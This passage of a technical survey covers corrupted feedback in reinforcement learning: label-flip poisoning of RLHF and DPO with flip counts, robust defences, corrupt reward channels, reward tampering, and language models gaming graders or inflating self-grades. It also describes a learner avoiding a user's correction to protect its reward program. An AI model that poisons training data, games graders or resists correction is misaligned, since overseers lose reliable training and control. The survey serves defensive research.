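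730 × 0.73 − 270 × 0.27 ≈ 460

Flipping a vote for A removes a pull of 0.73 towards A and adds a pull of 0.27 towards B, a total change of 1, so the attacker needs about 460 flips. Injecting a vote for B adds only the pull of 0.27, so the attacker needs about 1,700 injected votes. With 100,000 comparisons, the attacker needs a hundred times as many flips or injected votes.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study the general case of injecting comparisons, for both RLHF and DPO. They prove that an attacker can impose a target policy by injecting a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the clean dataset. For RLHF, these comparisons can even all be identical. The attacker must know the clean data and the training method, and be able to write answers with whatever features the attack requires.

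The theorem shows only that poison in proportion to the clean data is enough, although later papers cite it as proof that the attacker needs that much. Nika and colleagues' lower bound for DPO subtracts the number of clean comparisons, so it is uninformative when the clean dataset is large. A simple argument gives another lower bound. If feature vectors have length at most 1, each comparison's loss gradient has length at most 2β. The attacker must therefore inject at least |g|/(2β) comparisons to cancel g, the sum of the clean comparisons' gradients at the target. The length of this sum usually grows in proportion to the number of clean comparisons.

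*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves the same lower bound for flips. It also shows that for log-linear DPO, flipping a given comparison changes the total pull by the same amount whatever the current policy. The attacker must then choose a small set of fixed vectors that add up to −g. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general, and for some targets there is none, because flips can only use pairs already in the data. The paper gives one search method for finding the fewest flips in small datasets and a faster one for larger datasets.

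Yang and colleagues tested the methods on comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, searching for attacks that flipped seven of 50 comparisons and ten of 401. They first chose the flips and then took the resulting policy as the target, so a small attack was sure to exist. These small numbers therefore don't conflict with the need for poison in proportion to the clean data. For a fixed target that conflicts with the clean data, choosing the flips well avoids wasted ones, but the number needed still has to grow with the dataset.

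The exception is when the attacker only wants to change the model's behaviour on a feature that never varies in the clean comparisons, because the clean data then don't affect that feature's weight. Nika and colleagues' result for an attacker who faces no clean data suggests that a fixed number of injected comparisons is enough in this case, much like the near-constant poison counts in pretraining.

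### From false labels to a bad policy

A learner can defend itself by estimating the reward weights robustly. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) shows how the error in these weights limits the loss. If every feature vector has length at most 1 and the estimated weights are within a distance e of the true ones, the learner misjudges the reward of any answer by at most e. It may overrate the answer it chooses by up to e and underrate the best one by up to e, so its choice earns at most 2e less reward than the best answer. For linear rewards, the problem so reduces to logistic regression with false labels, and the paper derives a similar reduction for log-linear DPO.

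Zhou and colleagues also study corruption when readers' answers are randomised for privacy. Suppose 70% of readers prefer A, and each reader's device flips the answer with a known probability of 25%. The site then records 60% for A and can calculate the original 70% from the flip probability. If an attacker switches the votes of 10% of all readers from A to B before the randomisation, the corrected estimate falls to 60%. If the attacker does so afterwards, the recorded share falls from 60% to 50%, and the correction doubles that change, so the estimate falls from 70% to 50%. They prove that corruption after randomisation is also the harder case for RLHF and DPO.

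Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, a revision of a 2024 paper, allow a stronger attacker who inspects the dataset and alters a fraction η of the comparisons, including the answers themselves. They call this Huber contamination, but in the terms used here it is closer to nasty noise. Their general method has three steps:

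1. Fit the reward weights to the 1 − η share of the comparisons that those weights explain best. The algorithm alternates between choosing this share and refitting.
2. Build a set of all the weights that remain plausible.
3. Choose the policy whose lowest value over this set is highest, which is the pessimism described earlier for learning from logs.

Trimming works well when readers mostly agree. Suppose A would win 990 of 1,000 comparisons, but an attacker flips 50 of its wins. The 60 votes for B then look improbable, and discarding 50 of them leaves 940 to 10. The estimated lead is then 4.5, close to the true 4.6, compared with 2.8 without trimming. But if nobody attacks, discarding the 50 least probable votes removes all ten honest votes for B, and the estimated lead rises to the maximum the method allows.

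Mandal and colleagues assume a linear Markov decision process, and their guarantees depend on how well the data cover the possible situations. When coverage is uniform, the learner can skip steps 2 and 3 and use an existing corruption-robust algorithm with the estimated reward. The table shows how the loss depends on η, omitting constants and factors that depend on the number of features and time steps.

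| Condition on the data | Loss grows as | η = 1% | η = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | η·e^√(log(1/η)) | 0.086 | 0.0021 |
| Low relative condition number | η^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | √η | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The results in the lower two rows require only coverage relative to the policy the learner is compared with. The algorithm behind the middle row is also impractical, since with ten features, single-step problems and η = 1%, it would call another reinforcement learning algorithm on the order of 10¹¹ times. Zhou and colleagues criticised the results in the 2024 version as either suboptimal or incompletely proved. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to several agents whose preferences may differ, and also obtains a loss of order √η.

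### Treating flips as outliers

A learner can also keep every comparison and let the model explain away a few of them. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add an offset δᵢ to each comparison i, so that the probability of the recorded choice becomes

σ(r(winner) − r(loser) + δᵢ)

Their method, R³M, fits the rewards and offsets together and adds a penalty of λ·|δᵢ| for each offset, so that most offsets can stay at zero. This caps each comparison's pull on the rewards at λ. Suppose λ = 0.6 and the model currently scores the recorded loser 3 points above the recorded winner. Ordinary training would give this comparison a pull of 0.95, while R³M limits it to 0.6.

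For a finite list of prompts and answers, Bukharin and colleagues bound the average squared error in the estimated reward differences by the order of

(number of corrupted comparisons + number of prompt–answer pairs) / n

for n comparisons. The error therefore vanishes with more data only if the number of corrupted comparisons grows more slowly than n. At a fixed corruption rate η, an error of order √η may remain.

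This theorem doesn't show that the offsets help. Its penalty is so high that any nonzero offset adds more to the penalty than it improves the fit, so the best offsets are all zero and the method reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood. The case for R³M therefore rests on experiments with lower penalties. R³M did better than standard RLHF on three simulated robot tasks with several kinds of mistaken preference. A DPO version did better than ordinary DPO at dialogue and summarisation with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, both on the original data and after random flips. None of these errors came from an attacker who chose the flips to steer the model towards a target. Zhou and colleagues note that the theorem bounds the error in the reward but gives no guarantee for the final policy.

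### DPO with a limit on the number of flips

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, base a defence on the same property as their attack. Since flipping a given comparison always changes the total pull by the same amount, the learner can calculate before training how much damage each flip could do. This score depends on how far apart the two answers' features are, and is the same whichever label the learner sees. If at most C labels are false, the learner removes the C comparisons with the highest scores (*hard trimming*) or gives them less weight (*soft trimming*), without trying to work out which labels are false.

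Let s be the highest score that remains after hard trimming. The attack can then shift the average pull by at most

C·s/(n − C)

Yang and colleagues add to this the bias from discarding good data, then convert the total into a bound on how far the trained policy can be from the one clean data would have produced. The proof assumes log-linear policies and weights that stay within a bounded region during training.

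Trimming helps when a few comparisons have much higher scores than the rest, but it can increase the attack's effect when all comparisons have the same score, s. In that case, flipping 30% of labels could shift the average pull by 0.30·s without trimming and by 0.43·s with it, because the same number of false labels may remain among fewer comparisons.

The experiments are consistent with this. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons, which they describe as a stress test, and measured how far the trained policy diverged from one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the highest scores, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 with soft trimming and 0.018 with hard trimming. Trimming helped much less against an attack aimed at a target policy, where adding hard trimming to DPO with a penalty for moving away from its starting point lowered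 the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118. At attack budgets below 20%, the bias from the defences could outweigh their benefit.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another family of defences, which protect against every distribution of comparisons within some distance of the observed one. These defences don't require a model of how labels become false, but they can be overcautious, and practical versions often use approximations that weaken their robustness guarantee.

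### When the worst outcomes count most

The guarantees above concern average reward, but a developer may care more about the worst answers or the worst sessions. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that maximises *conditional value at risk*, the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.1, this is the average over the worst tenth of outcomes, and it becomes the ordinary average when α = 1.

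In each of T episodes, the learner follows a policy and receives one comparison between the result and a fixed reference. An adversary sees the true label and may flip it, up to C times in all. Rewards are linear in d features, the learner knows C, and it can solve the planning problem exactly. If it also knows the transition probabilities, its regret is on the order of

(d/κ)·√(T/α) + d·C/(κ·α)

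Reducing α from 1 to 0.1 therefore multiplies the clean cost by about 3 and the cost of corruption by 10.

To see why, we can write the average over the worst outcomes as a weighted average over all outcomes. If α is 1/10, an outcome in the worst tenth gets a weight of up to 10 and the others get 0, so that the average weight is 1. The errors from corruption may all fall on the outcomes with the highest weight, which multiplies them by 1/α. Ordinary estimation errors are spread over the whole run, and the bound on their weighted sum depends on the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Because no weight exceeds 1/α and the weights average 1, their squares average at most 1/α, which multiplies the bound by at most √(1/α).

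The two terms are equal when C = √(αT). For a million episodes, this happens at 1,000 flipped labels when α = 1 and about 316 when α = 0.1, so it takes fewer false labels to dominate the bound when the learner concentrates on bad outcomes. If the learner must also estimate the transition probabilities, the bound gains another term proportional to 1/α, even though Ni and Lai assume that nobody corrupts the transitions.

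In simulations with 6,000 episodes, 20 flips and α = 0.2, the algorithm had a regret of about 2,600 to 2,700 when it knew the transitions. A version that didn't reduce the weight of uncertain comparisons had about twice the regret. A learner that ignored corruption sometimes did better than both robust versions because it explored less. But with 80 flips, its range that was supposed to contain the true reward weights failed to do so in every trial.

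### What linear rewards and a known budget leave out

In a linear model, the features are fixed before training and only their weights change. If training changes all the parameters of a language model, false comparisons can alter the features too. Yang and colleagues show that the effect of flipping a comparison then generally depends on the current parameters, so scores calculated in advance no longer bound the damage. A large number of features, d, can also make a bound uninformative. For single-step tasks, the √η bound of Mandal and colleagues contains a factor of d^(3/2), while the largest possible reward is on the order of √d. With 1,000 features, and ignoring constants, the bound is informative only if the attacker alters fewer than about one comparison in a million.

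The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that all readers share one reward and that their labels differ only by chance. Suppose 70% of the site's readers always want short summaries and 30% always want long ones. The model fits this as a reward 0.85 higher for short summaries, and an algorithm that trims improbable labels would remove the minority's labels first, even though every label is honest. The data alone can't show whether the 30% are readers with different tastes or accounts run by an attacker.

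A developer also does not know how many labels are false. As with bandits, the developer has to choose a level of protection in advance, and with robust DPO this protection makes the learner discard or discount some good comparisons. A bound on the number of false labels may come from outside the data, for example from a limit on how many comparisons each annotator can submit, but the developer must still estimate how many annotators an attacker controls.

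## What if corruption depends on the state and has no budget?

The guarantees for Markov decision processes assume a limit on how much feedback an adversary can falsify. A faulty reward program has no such limit, because it can give the wrong reward every time the learner reaches a certain state. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learner trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The learner found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players without finishing the course.

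Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model such faults with a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. Each state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1, but the learner observes

r′(s) = f_s(r(s))

where f_s is a fixed function for that state. The true reward is the one the designers intended, and it serves as the clean reward even if no program ever computed it. On most of the course, f_s leaves the reward alone. In the lagoon, it turns a true reward of 0 into a high one.

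Nobody chooses f_s in response to the learner, so in that respect it is milder than the adversarial corruption of earlier sections. It can do more harm, though, because a learner keeps the behaviours that score best, which leads it to the states with the most inflated rewards. Once the boat has settled in the lagoon, almost every reward it receives is false. The total corruption C then grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a regret bound of order C guarantees nothing. More data doesn't help either, even with medians or trimmed means. These work when false records are a minority in each state, but every record from the lagoon is false in the same way.

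### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues first prove that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirrored one, in which a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead. The mirrored environment's corruption function first undoes this reversal and then applies the original corruption, so the learner observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both environments. If it earns a total true reward of G over T steps in the first, it earns T − G in the second.

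Let M and m be the highest and lowest true totals that any learner could earn in the first environment. The highest possible total in the mirror image is then T − m. The learner's two regrets add up to

(M − G) + [(T − m) − (T − G)] = M − m

so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. The worst possible learner has a regret of M − m, and choosing the environment that makes this difference largest gives the theorem.

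In the boat example, suppose each step in the race is worth 1 and each step in the lagoon 0, or the other way round, and the scores are the same in both cases. A boat that spends 900 of 1,000 steps in the lagoon loses 900 in the first case and 100 in the second. Splitting its time equally gives the smallest worst-case loss, which is 500 in either case.

With more states, the learner can do worse than the factor of one half suggests. Suppose ten states all show the same reward, but only one is truly worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Averaged over the ten possibilities for which state is the valuable one, any learner earns a tenth of the available reward, so in at least one case it loses at least nine tenths.

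Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most q states are corrupt and that the learner can reach any state and stay there. They also assume that good states are common, meaning that for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. Even so, a learner that maximises observed reward can lose 0.99 per step in an environment where only two of the 100 states are corrupt.

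A more careful Bayesian learner, which treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones, can lose just as much. After visiting every state, it settles on the one that seems best. But it cannot rule out an environment that would produce the same observations, where that state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1.

### Choosing at random above a threshold

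One response is to optimise less hard. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal of *quantilisation*. An agent picks at random from the top-scoring share of some base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, instead of taking the best-scoring action. Choosing from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as it is in the base distribution, so the expected harm is also at most ten times as high.

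Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to states. Their learner visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose that at most one of 1,000 states is corrupt, and set δ to 0.968. Since good states are common, about 32 or more should reach this threshold, and the chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 3.2%. Otherwise the learner earns at least 0.968 per step. Its average is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968 ≈ 0.94, and its regret is at most about 0.06 per step. In general, with S states and the best choice of δ, which is 1 − √(q/S), the regret per step is at most

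1 − (1 − √(q/S))²

This bound rises quickly with the share of corrupt states. It is 0.19 if 1% of them are corrupt and 0.53 if 10% are.

The learner has to randomise over states, because randomising over actions may not help. If 99 of 100 actions lead to the corrupt state, a learner that occasionally picks a random action will usually end up there. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies has a similar weakness, because thousands of them may circle the same lagoon. Everitt and colleagues give a version that counts the states from which each policy gets its reward, but it has to evaluate every policy and is far too slow to use.

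They tested the simpler version on a small grid with one corrupt square, where the observed reward was 1 but the true reward was 0. Q-learning spent nearly all its time there and earned a true reward of about 0.01 per step. When four other squares had a true reward of 0.9, quantilisation with a threshold of 0.8 earned 0.77 on average, although some runs still got stuck on the corrupt square. With only one good square, it earned 0.05. Most squares in these grids had a true reward of 0.1, so the assumption that good states are common didn't hold.

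### Feedback from somewhere else

The other solution is to give the learner better evidence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner observes a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other evidence to show that the observed reward is too high. With *decoupled feedback*, the learner can also observe a state's reward from other states. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. While in the kitchen, the robot could ask a person how good it is to stand in the shower.

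Suppose the kitchen and the shower are each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of the two places corrupts what the robot observes there. An ordinary learner observes a place's value only while in that place, and it sees 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Three possibilities remain: both observations are right, the shower is really worth 0, or the kitchen is really worth 1. If the robot can ask about both places from each of them and gets the same two answers, both observations must be right, because a wrong answer given in both places would mean both are corrupt. If the answers about the shower had differed, the robot would have needed to ask from a third place to determine the shower's value.

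The general theorem says that a learner can recover every true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of two conditions holds:

- The learner can observe the state's reward from some state known to be safe.
- The learner can observe it from more than 2q states, so that the correct observations outnumber the false ones.

Then the average regret of the careful Bayesian learner that failed above falls to zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning lets the learner observe each reward from only one place, so it can't meet the second condition if even one state may be corrupt.

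The theorem assumes that corruption depends on the state the learner is in, not the state it is asking about. That assumption fits a broken sensor, but it fails in the boat race, where the game's program would give the lagoon the same high score wherever the boat was. Decoupling would help there only if the learner had a second source of feedback, such as a person watching a recording of the lap.

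### When the learner can change its own reward

So far the corruption functions have been fixed, but in *reward tampering* the learner's actions change the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021, revised from a 2019 paper) analyses the incentive to tamper by using *causal influence diagrams*, which have an arrow from each variable to those it can affect. A learner can gain reward by influencing a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that variable, to its reward. Without such a path the learner has no incentive to influence the variable, though it may also lack the incentive when a path exists.

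In the main example, the designers want a learner to carry diamonds to a goal area, but the reward program mistakenly gives points for rocks and deducts points for diamonds. The learner can correct the program by visiting the user. It can also step on two switches that reverse the signs of these rewards. An ordinary learner makes both rewards positive and collects everything.

One remedy is for the learner to judge all its plans by its current reward program, so that it gains nothing from a more generous program later. But if the learner foresees that a corrected program would change its later actions, it has a reason to protect the current one, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though the current program will always guide its actions, it has no reason to avoid correction and ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

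A learner may also tamper with the program's inputs, as a self-driving car would if it exploited a GPS bug to appear to have arrived. The proposed remedy bases the reward on the learner's beliefs about the world instead of on its latest observation, but the reward program must then be able to interpret those beliefs correctly. Neither remedy would get the boat out of the lagoon, because the boat changes neither the program nor its inputs.

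Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built a simulated 3D world to test such incentives. The learner must collect apples, but its reward is stored as the distance between two blocks that it can push or carry. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports that a standard learner tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. Its average true return was 1.0, compared with 14.8 for a learner that couldn't touch its reward. Adding a penalty from a trained tampering detector didn't help, because the learner found a way to move the blocks that the detector often missed.

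Uesato and colleagues' own method uses *approval*, a score for how good an action is, including its long-term effects. At each step, the learner draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one and asks about the other. Suppose that moving a block adds 100 to whatever score comes back. The learner's choice of question doesn't depend on whether it moved the block, so on average the extra 100 favours no answer over another. In symbols, the learner changes its policy in proportion to

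(approval(k) + c) · ∇log π(k)

where k is the action it asks about and c is the corruption. The average of ∇log π(k) is always zero, and c is independent of k, so the term with c vanishes on average.

This method reduced tampering to 6% of episodes, the same rate as the learner with a secure reward, which also sometimes disturbed the blocks. Much of the improvement came from approval itself, since a version that asked about the action it had just taken tampered in only 18% of episodes. The proof also requires the corruption to add the same amount whichever action the learner asks about. This condition would fail if the learner had persuaded the supervisor to like one particular action.

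### Faulty graders for language models

Developers now train language models with automatic graders, which check a final answer or run a program against tests. Here, a corrupt state corresponds to a kind of answer that the grader wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and conclude that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In a controlled test by Egashira and colleagues, a grader that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced a model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. In a different experiment, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions at random lowered another model's accuracy on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Tolerance of random errors varies, though, and a third model collapsed at 30%.

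A model has to find an error before it can exploit it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Some models that had not cheated before did so more than 96% of the time after fine-tuning on data that included examples of cheating.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a counterpart of the no-free-lunch theorem for graders that accept every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. The full training record, including all answers, grades and model parameters, has the same distribution whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. A monitor that relies on this record alone therefore can't be guaranteed to detect the errors, even with more grades from the same grader. A monitor with prior information about which answers are correct could do better. Moya and colleagues propose having someone audit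 a sample of accepted answers and using the results to correct the training. In their language-model experiment, the grader's reward rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed this trend.

The simplest way to corrupt a reward is to let the model choose it. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade served as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward on a summarisation task rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. When the model graded itself but the grade didn't affect its reward, the gap between grade and accuracy fell from about 0.92 to 0.55. Separating the grade from the reward removed the incentive to inflate the grade, but the model still overrated its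 summaries.
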